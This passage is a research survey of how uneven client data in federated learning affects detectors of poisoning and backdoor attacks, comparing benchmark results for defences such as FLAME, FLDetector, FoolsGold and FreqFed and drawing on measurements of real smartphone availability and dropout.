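Researchers often simulate feature skew by adding random noise to the inputs. *A Federated Learning Benchmark on Tabular Data* (2024) describes a version in which client i of N receives Gaussian noise of level σ·i/N, where σ is the maximum. With 100 clients, client 1 has almost clean data and client 100 has the full noise, while class mixes and dataset sizes can stay the same. This resembles a range of cameras from good to bad, but it is a poor imitation of differences in handwriting, where the images are all clean and only the shapes vary. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* also tests a method that creates feature skew by choosing which examples go to which client, without altering them.

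A quantity-only split draws one set of shares for the whole shuffled dataset instead of one for each class. If the shares for five clients are 6%, 31%, 2%, 44% and 17%, then from 3,000 examples they get 180, 930, 60, 1,320 and 510, all with roughly the same class mix. With three passes over the data and batches of 64, the clients take between three and 63 steps. The shares can come from a Dirichlet distribution or, as in FedNoisy, from a log-normal one. If a detector flags honest clients in such a test, differences in class mix are unlikely to be the reason.

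Li and colleagues included six splits of this kind in one benchmark and found that label skew reduced accuracy more than quantity skew. They tested training without attackers, so label skew is not necessarily harder for detectors too. A rule based on update length, for example, may react mainly to quantity.

Natural splits leave the examples with whoever produced them. FEMNIST contains handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes, and each client has the characters that one person wrote. Khan and colleagues used a version with 671,585 images from 3,400 writers. They also used a dataset from StackOverflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with about 136 million examples from 342,477 users. Other datasets group tweets by user, celebrity photographs by the person they show, and medical data by hospital.

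Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, recommend natural splits as the main test and Dir(α) as a controlled addition. They argue that a fixed α mainly changes label proportions and omits the long tail of client sizes and the joining and leaving of clients, which makes training look faster and smoother than it would be in deployment. Khan and colleagues are more favourable to Dir(α) because they consider its client sizes similar to those in real datasets. Both can be right because the spread of client sizes depends on α. The spread is large at α = 0.1 but only a third of the average size at α = 0.9, so Dir(α) alone cannot produce mild label skew with very unequal client sizes.

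In FEMNIST's natural split, a writer's style, choice of characters and amount of data vary together, and no setting changes one without the others. The dataset also has no information about the writer's phone or connection. Nguyen and colleagues describe a compromise for when only central data is available. Researchers fit a mixture of Dirichlet distributions to the class mixes seen in a live federated system, then draw simulated clients from the fitted model.

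### Simulating slow devices and lost connections

Dividing a dataset among simulated clients gives them different data but identical hardware. The simplest way to add unreliable clients is random dropout, in which every selected client fails with the same probability. This shrinks rounds but does not make any kind of honest client look unusual, because clients with rare data are no more likely to fail than others.

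A deadline is different because it removes or shortens the work of particular clients. Suppose every phone takes two training steps per second and the server allows 30 seconds, enough for 60 steps. In the Dir(0.1) example above, client 2 needs 84 steps and misses the deadline. If the server drops late clients, it loses most of the examples of classes A and C. If it accepts partial work, client 2 sends a shorter update than it would have sent after all 84 steps. A split that varies client size can therefore create stragglers even when every phone is equally fast.

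Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, built TFLlib, a simulator that adds differences in clients' hardware and connections. It draws a device score and a connection score for each client from a normal distribution centred on 0 and truncated to the range from 0 to 1. A higher device score means a slower device, which makes fewer passes over its data, and a higher connection score means that the server is more likely to lose the client's update. A separate setting controls the spread of each score, and when both settings are 1, all clients are equally fast and reliable.

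Chen and colleagues compare an "ideal" condition, with IID data and identical devices, with a "practical" one, which uses Dir(0.9) and a setting of 0.9 for both scores. Their experiments have 100 clients, and ten join each round. The practical condition is fairly mild, because Dir(0.9) is less skewed than the Dir(0.5) used in many other studies and most clients have scores well below one half.

The simulator also treats the device and connection scores as independent, although a cheap phone may well have a poor connection too. TFLlib gives clients with more data fewer passes. Making passes inversely proportional to the number of examples cancels out the effect of data quantity on update length.

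Chen and colleagues found that several attacks became weaker or less stable in the practical condition. Their comparison changes label skew, device speed and connections together, so it does not show which of these affected the attacks. They also ran no defence, so they have not tested a detector on TFLlib's slow honest clients.

Another approach replays logs from real devices, called traces. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the FedScale benchmark assigns each dataset's examples to their real owners and uses traces to determine when clients take part. A trace can preserve patterns that independent random scores miss, such as phones that are available only at night, but how well it does so depends on the smartphone measurements behind it. The data and the logged devices may also belong to different people, in which case the simulation still has to match devices to data.

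### What 50 defence papers used

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers from leading venues on defences against poisoning and recorded how the defences were tested. About half of the papers used IID data. Among the rest, natural splits were most common, followed by artificial ones such as FCJ, Dir(α) and McMahan and colleagues' shards. About 30% of the papers used MNIST, and 20% used FEMNIST.

An IID test is the easiest case for a detector, so a low false positive rate there is little evidence of how the detector treats honest clients with unusual data. Testing on MNIST makes the problem worse because attacks do little damage to models trained on it. In Khan and colleagues' experiment with a trimmed mean and 20% malicious clients, an attack lowered an MNIST model's accuracy by less than one percentage point when the clients trained by federated averaging. On CIFAR-10 the drop reached 50 points.

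Only 12 of the 50 papers (24%) tested a cross-device system. The others assumed a small population in which every client joins each round. Khan and colleagues consider FLDetector and FedRecover incompatible with cross-device training. Both are well-known defences that depend on each client's past updates.

About 40% of the papers used FedSGD, a simpler method in which each client computes one gradient per round instead of training for many steps. This hides some heterogeneity because clients with more data take no extra steps, so quantity skew cannot make their updates longer, and slow phones have no partial training to send.

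Finally, two of the 50 papers (4%) reported results for individual clients. The others gave only the global model's accuracy, which can stay high while a detector repeatedly excludes a small group of honest clients, because their data makes up little of the test set. Khan and colleagues trained a model on FEMNIST with a trimmed mean and found that accuracy varied a lot between writers even without an attack. Under attack, the global model reached 66% accuracy, but accuracy was lower for most individual writers.

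### The SoK benchmark

Two groups have since built shared benchmarks, which run many attacks and defences under the same conditions. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran every combination with both IID and Dir(0.5) data, and with both FedSGD and a method that uses several local training steps, for a total of 2,040 settings. All clients joined every round, and none was slow or dropped out.

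The defences generally did worse on uneven data. One of them, FLAME, groups updates by angle, keeps the main cluster, shortens long updates and adds noise. On MNIST with FedSGD, its average accuracy over the eight attacks that manipulate updates was 94.4% with IID data and 55.0% with Dir(0.5). With no attacker, the average over all defences fell only from 96.9% to 93.7%, so the skew alone does not explain FLAME's drop in accuracy. The cause is less clear on CIFAR-10, where FLAME fell from 74.6% to 51.7% but the average without an attacker also fell, from 74.7% to 63.0%.

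The size of the effect depended on the training method. With several local steps on CIFAR-10, FLAME fell only from 75.3% to 68.0%, and a few defences did slightly better on uneven data than on IID data. FLTrust, which relies on clean server data, was the most stable, falling from 95.4% to 88.3% on MNIST with FedSGD. Zhang and colleagues attribute its strength partly to a server dataset that follows the same distribution as the clients' data, an advantage a real server might lack.

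Results for backdoor attacks were more mixed. On MNIST with FedSGD, attacks succeeded 11.8% of the time against FLAME with IID data and 30.3% with Dir(0.5). Against FoolsGold, a defence that distrusts clients whose updates are too similar, the success rate fell from 58.4% to 21.7%. Uneven data helps such a defence because it makes honest clients' updates less alike. However, FoolsGold's models were poor in both cases, with an average accuracy of 69.6% on IID data and 62.4% on uneven data.

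The benchmark has only two levels of heterogeneity, so it cannot show whether performance declines gradually or drops sharply at some point. Zhang and colleagues measured model accuracy and attack success but did not report how many honest and malicious clients each defence excluded. A defence that failed on uneven data may therefore have discarded too many honest clients, kept too many malicious ones, or both. Zhang and colleagues also note that researchers have rarely tested defences under feature skew or differences in data quality.

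### BackFed

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) focuses on backdoors and does report detection rates. It first compares earlier papers, which used α = 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9, along with different numbers of attackers and different rules for selecting clients. By the measure in the table above, clients at α = 0.2 are about twice as concentrated as clients at α = 0.9.

Dao and colleagues split CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with Dir(0.5) and select ten in each round. For FEMNIST they keep the natural split by writer, with 3,550 writers and 30 in each round. They also include tweets and Reddit comments grouped by user. An attacker controls 10% of the clients, and the server selects clients at random. Quantity skew has less effect in these tests because each client trains on at most 500 examples and the server gives every update the same weight. Dir(0.5) therefore describes a different population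 here than in a study without these limits.

The table gives results for six detectors against a backdoor with a fixed pattern. Precision is the share of flagged clients that are malicious. Recall is the true positive rate.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: precision / recall | FEMNIST: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% / 83.0% | 26.3% / 26.3% |
| FLDetector | 40.0% / 20.0% | 10.6% / 21.4% |
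| RFLBAT | 26.3% / 36.2% | 18.1% / 23.5% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7% / 66.6% | 29.5% / 42.7% |
| DeepSight | 6.7% / 10.4% | 58.1% / 93.7% |
| FLAME | 4.1% / 11.5% | 13.5% / 69.4% |

The ranking of the detectors almost reverses between CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST. Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates with the lowest Krum scores, was the best detector on CIFAR-10 but caught about a quarter of the attackers on FEMNIST. DeepSight, which estimates from each model what kind of data it was trained on, caught about one in ten on CIFAR-10 and more than nine in ten on FEMNIST.

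Some of these figures are worse than chance. In CIFAR-10 rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of the selected clients are malicious on average, so flagging clients at random would give a precision of about 15%. FLAME's precision was 4.1%, which means it flagged honest clients at a higher rate than malicious ones. On FEMNIST, where chance is about 10%, FLDetector did no better than random flagging. It compares a client's update with that client's earlier ones, but the average client joins less than once in 100 rounds, so there is usually no earlier update to use.

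The reversal cannot be attributed to natural heterogeneity alone. Between the two columns, Dao and colleagues changed the split, but they also changed the images from colour photographs to grey characters, the network from large to small, the number of clients per round from ten to 30, and the average number of attackers per round from one to three. Their reported tests use no other value of α, so they do not show what happens on a single dataset as the clients become more uneven.

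Dao and colleagues also gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not know. This explains why its precision and recall are always equal. It also explains its false positive rate of 0% in rounds without attackers, where the number was zero and it therefore flagged no clients. In the same test, FLAME flagged 39.3% of the honest clients, DeepSight 25.6% and BackdoorIndicator 99.1%.

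Dao and colleagues point out that papers often leave out whether the malicious clients all have the same dataset. They found that the effectiveness of Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two attacks designed to make backdoors last, depended on this setting. When the attackers had different data, their updates pointed in different directions and partly worked against one another. Malicious clients with the same dataset send similar updates for a reason unrelated to the backdoor. Among uneven honest clients, a detector could learn to recognise that similarity and appear to have found the attack.

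## Experiments that vary the clients' data

In Dao and colleagues' benchmark, the best detector on CIFAR-10 was one of the weakest on FEMNIST, but the two tests differed in so many ways that the cause is unclear. To isolate the effect of heterogeneity on a detector, researchers have to keep the attack the same and change only how they divide the data among clients. Ye and colleagues did this with nine backdoor detectors.

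### The design of the main study

Ye and colleagues simulated 100 clients, and the server picked 25 of them in each round. Thirty percent of the clients were malicious, or seven to eight in a typical round, and each poisoned a fifth of its data. They all used the same attack, in which each client trains on one piece of a trigger pattern and the finished model reacts to the whole pattern.

The study used six datasets. Four of them have no natural division among clients: EMNIST (handwritten characters), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same number of photographs as CIFAR-10, in 100 classes) and CINIC-10 (ten classes and 4.5 times as many images as CIFAR-10). The team divided each of these evenly and then in six uneven ways: two classes per client, three classes per client, Dir(0.5), Dir(0.1), random noise on the images, and a split that varied only the quantity of data. FEMNIST added differences in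 handwriting. LOAN contains loan applications grouped by US state, so its 51 clients differ in both the amount and the content of their data.

Ye and colleagues measured backdoor accuracy, the share of inputs with the trigger that the model classifies as the attacker wants. They counted a defence as successful if backdoor accuracy fell below 20% and accuracy on ordinary inputs dropped by no more than three percentage points. They judged FLDetector by its true positive rate instead, because it needs several rounds of history before it can act, and by then the backdoor has taken hold and fades slowly.

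This criterion applies to the model, so a detector can discard many honest clients and still pass if the model stays accurate. Ye and colleagues also report true positive and true negative rates, but only for CIFAR-10, where a true positive rate above 95% was generally enough for success. With seven or eight malicious clients in a round, a detector with a 95% rate misses one poisoned update every two or three rounds on average.

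### How skew defeats each detector

The table lists the main failures under the artificial splits.

| Detector | Where it failed | Backdoor accuracy after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Dir(0.1) | 91.87% |
| FreqFed | Dir(0.1) | 93.45% |
| FLDetector | Dir(0.1) | 96.3% |
| FLShield | Dir(0.1), two classes per client | over 93% |
| FoolsGold | all label skew | over 92% |
| CrowdGuard | all label skew, quantity skew | over 90% |
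| FLTrust | non-IID data generally | over 92% |
| FL-Defender | all label skew, noise, quantity skew | over 95% under label skew |
| Multi-metrics | non-IID data generally | mostly over 90% |

FLAME clusters clients by the distances from each client's update to every other update. With IID data, the honest clients formed one dense group. Under Dir(0.5) they spread out, but the detector still caught most malicious clients because FLAME's clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, leaves out every client outside the largest group. Under Dir(0.1), the malicious clients' distances looked like those of the honest ones.

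FreqFed uses the same distances and clustering, but it first converts each update into frequency components. The idea is that a backdoor ties particular patterns to particular outputs, which shifts the update's energy towards certain frequencies. Under Dir(0.1) and under quantity skew, ordinary differences between clients changed the frequencies more than the backdoor did.

Multi-metrics adds up each client's distances to all the others and drops a fixed number of clients. The total doesn't show which clients an update is close to, and the right number to drop is hard to know.

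FLTrust compares each client's update with one the server computes by training on its own clean data. On non-IID data, it caught only 45% to 55% of malicious clients. An honest client whose data differs from the server's also sends an update that is far from this reference. Ye and colleagues found it hard to choose a threshold that worked across settings.

FL-Defender looks only at the network's last layer, which a client's class mix also affects, so label skew hides the trace of the backdoor. It also builds its reference by taking the median of the clients' distance lists one position at a time, and some of those medians can come from malicious clients. This explains why, under noise and quantity skew, backdoor accuracy fell by only 14 to 23 percentage points even though honest and malicious clients were clearly separate in the plots.

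FLDetector predicts a client's next update from its previous one:

predicted Δₖ in round t = Δₖ in round t−1 + H (Gₜ − Gₜ₋₁)

Here Gₜ − Gₜ₋₁ is the change in the global model, and H is a matrix that estimates how gradients respond to such a change. A client looks suspicious if its updates keep differing from the predicted ones. Each client has its own H, but the server estimates a single H for all clients from the history of the global model. When clients' data differs a lot, this shared estimate fits few of them, so honest clients' updates also differ from the predictions.

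FoolsGold, which distrusts similar updates, compares clients' last layers and measures how close each client's is to its nearest neighbour. This worked under noise and quantity skew, but not under label skew, because the malicious clients also had different class mixes and so their last layers no longer matched.

The last two detectors send each client's model to other clients, called validators, which run it on their own data. CrowdGuard compares the model's hidden-layer activations with those of the global model. If an honest client has mostly pictures of ships, its model tends to predict "ship", and a validator with few ships cannot easily distinguish it from a backdoored model that favours the attacker's label. Under quantity skew, some honest clients have very little data, so their models overfit and behave unlike other honest models. CrowdGuard succeeded under only one kind of skew,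 noise.

FLShield measures how much a client's model changes the loss on each class, compared with the previous global model. A backdoored model tends to have a higher loss on ordinary pictures, even when it classifies them correctly. An honest model also tends to have a higher loss on classes missing from its client's data. This effect was small with mild skew, but under Dir(0.1) or with two classes per client it made honest clients look malicious.

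### Which kinds of skew matter most

Label skew harmed detection the most, and the harm grew as clients became more uneven. Noise on the images made almost no difference. Most detectors also succeeded on FEMNIST, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the ease of the task. However, they gave each client samples from several writers, which averages out individual handwriting and made the clients more alike than if each had held one writer's samples.

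Quantity skew weakened FLAME, FreqFed and CrowdGuard. Small datasets made some honest clients' models erratic and left a weaker trace of the backdoor in some malicious clients' updates.

On LOAN, which mixes several kinds of skew, only FL-Defender and FoolsGold succeeded. Both examine only the last layer and had failed under label skew. The states have similar shares of good and bad loans, so on this dataset little except the backdoor disturbed that layer. The best thing to measure therefore depends on the kind of skew, which the server cannot determine because it has no access to the clients' data.

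Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Two Heads Are Better than One*, tested several of the same detectors under five kinds of skew. Their experiments used 100 clients, ten per round, and 20% of them were malicious. The table gives backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the type of attack that Ye and colleagues used.

| Detector | IID | Dir(0.3) | FCJ, b = 0.3 | Two classes per client | Noise | Quantity skew |
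|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 6.3% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 12.9% | 9.6% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 3.6% | 10.3% | 8.9% | 18.8% | 8.4% | 19.2% |
| FLDetector | 1.0% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 26.9% | 10.5% | 33.3% |
| FreqFed | 3.1% | 23.5% | 11.0% | 71.7% | 10.2% | 71.4% |

Noise again has little effect, as does the FCJ split, which is nearly IID at this setting. But quantity skew is at least as harmful as two classes per client for three of the four detectors, and nearly as harmful for FreqFed. This may be partly because Lyu and colleagues' quantity split was more uneven than Ye and colleagues' (Dirichlet parameter 0.3 instead of 0.5). The two studies' results also conflict. FreqFed failed here with two classes per client but succeeded in Ye and colleagues' test, whereas FLTrust failed in that test but kept backdoor accuracy below 19% in all of Lyu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests.

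Difficult tasks can affect detection much as heterogeneity does. Ye and colleagues' detectors did slightly worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 and failed in almost every setting on CINIC-10. Larger networks also led to more failures. On CINIC-10, honest and malicious clients overlapped even with IID data. Honest updates evidently spread out on a hard task whatever data the clients hold, so when a detector fails on a hard dataset with heterogeneous clients, heterogeneity is not necessarily the cause.

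Khan and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, using a trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. Without an attack, making the clients' data more uneven, from Dir(0.5) to Dir(0.1), lowered accuracy from 88% to 86%. Under an untargeted attack, the same change lowered it from 80% to 59%. Uneven data alone explains only two points of that 21-point drop, so most of it came from the rule's weaker protection.

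### Missed attackers and wrongly flagged honest clients

Backdoor accuracy mainly shows how many malicious clients a detector misses. In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) also examined the honest clients. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with Dir(0.3), selected ten per round and made one client malicious.

The malicious client's dataset was ordinary in size and class mix. Its updates were slightly shorter than those of most honest clients and pointed in an unremarkable direction. Some honest clients had a lot of data and very uneven classes. Li, Gu and colleagues found that the clients with the longest and most variable updates were misjudged most often. Similarly, in the worked example, the honest client with the rare class was further from the cluster than the attacker.

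Quantity skew may explain part of this pattern. At Dir(0.3), the standard deviation of the number of examples per client is about 57% of the average, and clients with more data take more training steps. Li, Gu and colleagues did not separate the effect of data quantity from that of class mix.

They also measured both error rates for several detectors at three levels of skew. For FLAME, the table shows the share of malicious clients caught, then the share of honest clients flagged.

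| Dataset | Dir(0.9) | Dir(0.6) | Dir(0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0% / 33.4% | 69.0% / 36.8% | 62.0% / 37.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.0% / 22.6% | 95.0% / 22.8% | 5.0% / 32.8% |
| EMNIST | 100.0% / 22.0% | 97.0% / 22.3% | 9.0% / 32.1% |

The two rates are linked. Each round had one malicious client and nine honest ones, so on CIFAR-100 at Dir(0.9) FLAME flagged an average of 0.97 + 9 × 0.226 = 3.0 clients per round. At Dir(0.3) it flagged 0.05 + 9 × 0.328, also 3.0. The total is three in every EMNIST setting and four in every CIFAR-10 setting. More skew changed which clients FLAME flagged but not how many, so for every attacker it missed, it excluded one more honest client.

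On CIFAR-100 at Dir(0.3), FLAME caught 5% of attackers, while flagging three in ten clients at random would catch 30%. Even at the mildest skew, where FLAME caught nearly every attacker, it discarded between a fifth and a third of honest clients.

On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy fell only from 92.1% at Dir(0.9) to 91.8% at Dir(0.3), while backdoor accuracy rose from 9.9% to 88.5%. The attack began at round 1,000 of 1,200, when the model had probably already learned most of its task.

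Discarding honest clients did much more harm in *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026). Its experiments used 20 clients, four of them malicious, with data split by Dir(0.5), and all 20 joined every round. FLAME caught at least 99.8% of the malicious clients on four image datasets but also flagged 31% to 32% of the honest ones, or about five of the 16, so it kept about 11 clients per round, one more than half. The share of honest clients flagged was nearly the same on MNIST, the easiest dataset, and CIFAR-100, the hardest, which suggests that it reflects the minimum size of FLAME's main cluster and depends little on how many clients were unusual.

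FLAME kept backdoor accuracy at about 2% or less on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But its average accuracy on ordinary inputs was 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and 56.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 90.1% and 69.8% for plain averaging. Both results fail Ye and colleagues' criterion. Some of the loss may come from the noise that FLAME adds to the model.

Snowball, another detector in the same tests, clusters updates and keeps a small trusted set. It caught every malicious client on the two CIFAR datasets but also flagged 87.6% of honest clients, leaving about two of every 16. FLShield flagged fewer than 10% of honest clients on these datasets but caught only 12% to 33% of malicious ones. In Ye and colleagues' study, FLShield had succeeded on CIFAR-10 at the same level of skew.

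Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector on 300 FEMNIST writers, 60 of them malicious, after adding slight noise to the inputs or the labels. FLDetector flagged no clients, whether they trained with FedSGD or with federated averaging, so its false positive rate was zero even though it missed all 60 malicious clients. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it flagged every malicious client and no honest ones.

Khan and colleagues explain that FEMNIST writers differ more from one another than the simulated clients in the other two datasets do, so honest updates lie further apart and a malicious one can blend in. All the writers joined every round, so a lack of history is not the cause. But FEMNIST also has 62 classes instead of ten, and its test had three times as many clients, so differences in handwriting may not be the whole explanation.

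### Where detectors start to fail

Ye and colleagues tested three of the best detectors on increasingly uneven client data, going from ten classes per client to one and from Dir(1.0) to Dir(0.1), and found a point at which each one failed. On CIFAR-10, FLAME stopped working once the split was more uneven than Dir(0.4). On CINIC-10, FLShield failed even with IID data.

The main experiments give rougher limits for the other defenses. FreqFed and FLDetector succeeded at Dir(0.5) but failed at Dir(0.1) on CIFAR-10. FLShield began to fail somewhere between those two values, and also failed when the number of classes per client dropped from three to two.

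A limit expressed as a value of α is hard to interpret. FLAME succeeded on CIFAR-10 with two classes per client, where two random examples from one client share a class half the time. It failed at Dir(0.3), where they share a class only about a third of the time, so the concentration of classes alone doesn't explain the failure. Dir(0.3) also gives clients very different amounts of data, while the two-class split gives them similar amounts. FLAME succeeded on CIFAR-10 with quantity skew alone, so the failure may come from the combination of class skew and quantity skew.

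Ye and colleagues' limit of Dir(0.4) is not a safe limit for FLAME in general, because the limit varies between studies. In Li, Gu and colleagues' tests, FLAME already missed 31% of attackers on CIFAR-10 at Dir(0.6), which is a milder skew. It still caught 95% on CIFAR-100 at Dir(0.6), although CIFAR-100 is supposed to be the harder task. Abacha and colleagues found almost no misses on either dataset at Dir(0.5). The studies also differed in training length and in the number of malicious clients per round, which was one in ten for Li, Gu and colleagues, four in 20 for Abacha and colleagues, and seven or eight in 25 for Ye and colleagues.

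### When malicious clients look more regular than honest ones

Ye and colleagues also tested an extreme case on CIFAR-10, in which each honest client had pictures from only one class. The malicious clients gave a false label to unusual pictures, unlike those of the honest clients. Each client then labeled pictures that the others did not have, and no client could check another's labels. This comes close to the two-scenario argument, in which honest and malicious clients send the same messages.

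Eight of the nine detectors failed, and two of them rated malicious clients above honest ones. The honest clients' updates differed so much that the global model learned little from them and more from the malicious clients, whose updates agreed with one another. FLDetector's matrix H is computed from the global model's history, so it predicted malicious updates better than honest ones. Malicious models also had very low errors on malicious validators' data, so FLShield gave them better scores than honest models.

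FoolsGold was the only detector to succeed, because the malicious clients drew their images from the same distribution and sent very similar updates, while the honest clients' updates differed widely. Ye and colleagues consider this advantage fragile, since an attacker could get around it.

FoolsGold also needs several malicious clients to compare. In Li, Gu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with one malicious client, its flagging was close to random. It flagged 44.0% of malicious clients and 44.3% of honest ones at Dir(0.9), and 60.5% and 57.2%, respectively, at Dir(0.3).

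### Is detection hopeless?

Ye and colleagues expect better measurements or clustering to bring only marginal gains in detecting backdoors before the server combines the updates, because non-IID data can make honest and malicious clients indistinguishable. They still recommend FLAME, FreqFed and FLShield where clients differ only mildly. They also suggest personalised federated learning, in which each client keeps part of the model to itself or adapts the shared model to its own data, so that a backdoor in the shared model does less harm.

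Their argument is strongest when heterogeneity is extreme. Detection that relies on updates must fail at some level of heterogeneity, but this does not show that any particular group of clients has reached that level. Several of their detectors succeeded at Dir(0.5), with three classes per client and with noisy images.

Ye and colleagues also argue that even one undetected poisoned update can spread a backdoor to all clients and make later detection harder. Their own results count against this, since defences generally succeeded when they caught more than 95% of malicious clients, even though that rate lets some poisoned updates through. In Abacha and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, FLAME missed a few malicious clients, but backdoor accuracy stayed near 2%.

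Abacha and colleagues' own detector, FedSurrogate, is evidence that false positives can be much lower than FLAME's. It finds the layers in which clients' updates disagree most and clusters clients using only those layers. It uses scores from earlier rounds to restore wrongly suspected clients and remove suspicious ones from the trusted group. At Dir(0.5), it caught 98.8% to 99.8% of malicious clients on the two CIFAR datasets and flagged 2.3% to 9.1% of honest ones. The model's accuracy was 2.4 points lower than with plain averaging on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 points lower on CIFAR-100.

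Abacha and colleagues report detection rates at only one level of skew, Dir(0.5). Their malicious clients made five passes over their data, while honest clients made two. Ye and colleagues found that FLAME, FreqFed, FLDetector and FLShield all did better when malicious clients trained for longer, so the extra training may have made the attackers easier to detect for reasons unrelated to their goal. FedSurrogate's errors also depend strongly on a threshold. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 cut the false positive rate from 24.7% to 3.7%. Abacha and colleagues chose 0.4 by comparing error rates, which a real server could not do without knowing which clients were malicious.

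*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) reports another exception. In its tests, methods based on nearest neighbour mixing performed about the same on IID and non-IID data, while FLAME caught up to 99% of malicious clients but flagged up to 38% of honest ones. As the worked example showed, though, mixing can hide an attacker who stays close to the cluster.

Other results support the pessimists. Ye and colleagues used one fairly simple attack for nearly all their experiments, reasoning that any detector that failed against it would also fail against better ones. This makes the detection failures they report more convincing than the successes. When Li, Gu and colleagues tried four stealthier attacks on CIFAR-10, FLAME caught at most 30.5% of malicious clients, even at Dir(0.9).

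The design has other limitations. Ye and colleagues always used the same trigger and target label, and they acknowledge that their two forms of feature skew are too simple to represent real differences between clients. A 30% share of malicious clients is also high for a system with millions of phones.

Defences can also fail for reasons other than heterogeneity. Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, tested defences on records of network traffic, which a model classifies as harmless or as a type of cyberattack. They divided the data among ten clients at four levels of skew and kept the server's clean data separate from the clients' data. Each figure below is the average backdoor accuracy over six runs with different random seeds.

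| Defence | Dir(0.1) | Dir(0.3) | Dir(1) | Dir(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| FLTrust | 86% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| RepGuard | 48% | 64% | 58% | 94% |

FLTrust was no better than plain averaging at Dir(10), where clients' data are almost alike, so skew cannot explain its failure there. Tusar and Sazid's own method, RepGuard, compares how clients' models represent the server's clean data. It did best when clients' data differed most and barely helped when they were most similar. Ye and colleagues found the reverse for most detectors.

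The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation across seeds of 10 to 31 percentage points in this and a related set of tests. RepGuard's backdoor accuracy at Dir(0.1) was 36% with three seeds and 48% with six. Testing each level of skew with a single run could therefore give a wrong estimate of the level at which a detector fails.

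## Measurements from real devices and platforms

When researchers divide a dataset among simulated clients, they decide how much the honest clients differ. Measurements on real phones show differences that this split leaves out, including when a phone can train and how its camera records a scene. Operators also report how often phones drop out and how much information the server has about each client.

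### One week on 136,000 smartphones

Several simulations still rely on data from 2020. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data*, used a keyboard app to log one week of activity on 136,000 phones. The app's 180 million entries recorded every change in charging, battery level, network and screen lock, showing when each phone met the usual conditions for training.

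The hardware measurements were much more limited. The logs covered more than a thousand phone models, but the team timed training on only three and matched the others to these, mostly by benchmark scores. The connection speeds came from thirty volunteers' phones.

The training was simulated. Each client received a randomly chosen log of real activity, a hardware profile and a share of one of four datasets, and the server selected 100 available clients per round. On average, 11.6% of selected clients in the simulation failed to upload an update, even with the deadline that gave the shortest training time. Yang and colleagues sorted these failures by cause.

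| Cause | What happened | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Communication took more than three times the average | A small part, typically under 5% |
| Interruption | The owner used the phone (46% of interruptions), unplugged it (37%) or changed network (18%) | Depended moderately on the deadline |
| Slow training | The phone did not finish in time | Most failures when the deadline was tight |

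Some cheap phones with a lot of data missed even the best deadline. In the test on text typed in the keyboard app, 14% of clients failed when only hardware differed and 2.5% when only availability differed.

Availability mattered more for accuracy, however. On the same text, differences in availability lowered accuracy by 9.5% in relative terms and differences in hardware by 0.4%, probably because availability determines which phones take part at all. When the model reached its target accuracy, more than 30% of phones had never contributed, and the most active 30% had done 81% of the computation. With identical, always-available phones, the most active 30% did 54%.

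A phone that sends no update cannot be wrongly flagged, but if only a few phones of its kind do send updates, those updates have fewer similar ones around them and stand out more when a detector searches for clusters.

Abdelmoniem, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Device and Behavioral Heterogeneity in Federated Learning*, ran about 1,500 configurations on the same simulator and logs and reached a different result. In most cases, hardware differences reduced average accuracy more than availability differences did, while availability differences made accuracy less even across clients. They chose a deadline close to the shortest workable one, which penalises slow phones and may explain the disagreement.

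The keyboard app's users lived mainly in Southeast Asia and Latin America. Yang and colleagues also assigned logs to datasets at random, although a person's habits and data may be related. They checked this on the typed text, where they knew which log belonged to which user, and found that the true pairing gave almost the same accuracy as the random one. The check does not show whether the two pairings would give the same outliers.

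Most phones in these logs are available less than 40% of the time. Two newer simulations, *Robust Synchronisation for Federated Learning in The Face of Correlated Device Failure* (2026) and *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026), take their availability data from them. In *Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn*, Garg, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare traces from Google, Meta, LinkedIn and a public dataset, and report average availability between 15% and roughly 50%.

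### Dropout in live systems

Google described its production system in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019). About ten million phones were active each day, and between 6% and 10% of selected phones dropped out of a round, with more dropping out by day than by night. To compensate, the server selected 130% of the phones it needed. In a log of about 1.5 million training sessions, 75% succeeded, 2% were interrupted, and 22% finished but reported after the server had stopped accepting results.

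Most of those late results occur because the server selects more phones than it needs. If it invites 130 phones and stops at 100 updates, the slowest 30, or 23%, are left out, so the cutoff removes many unusual clients before a detector could examine them.

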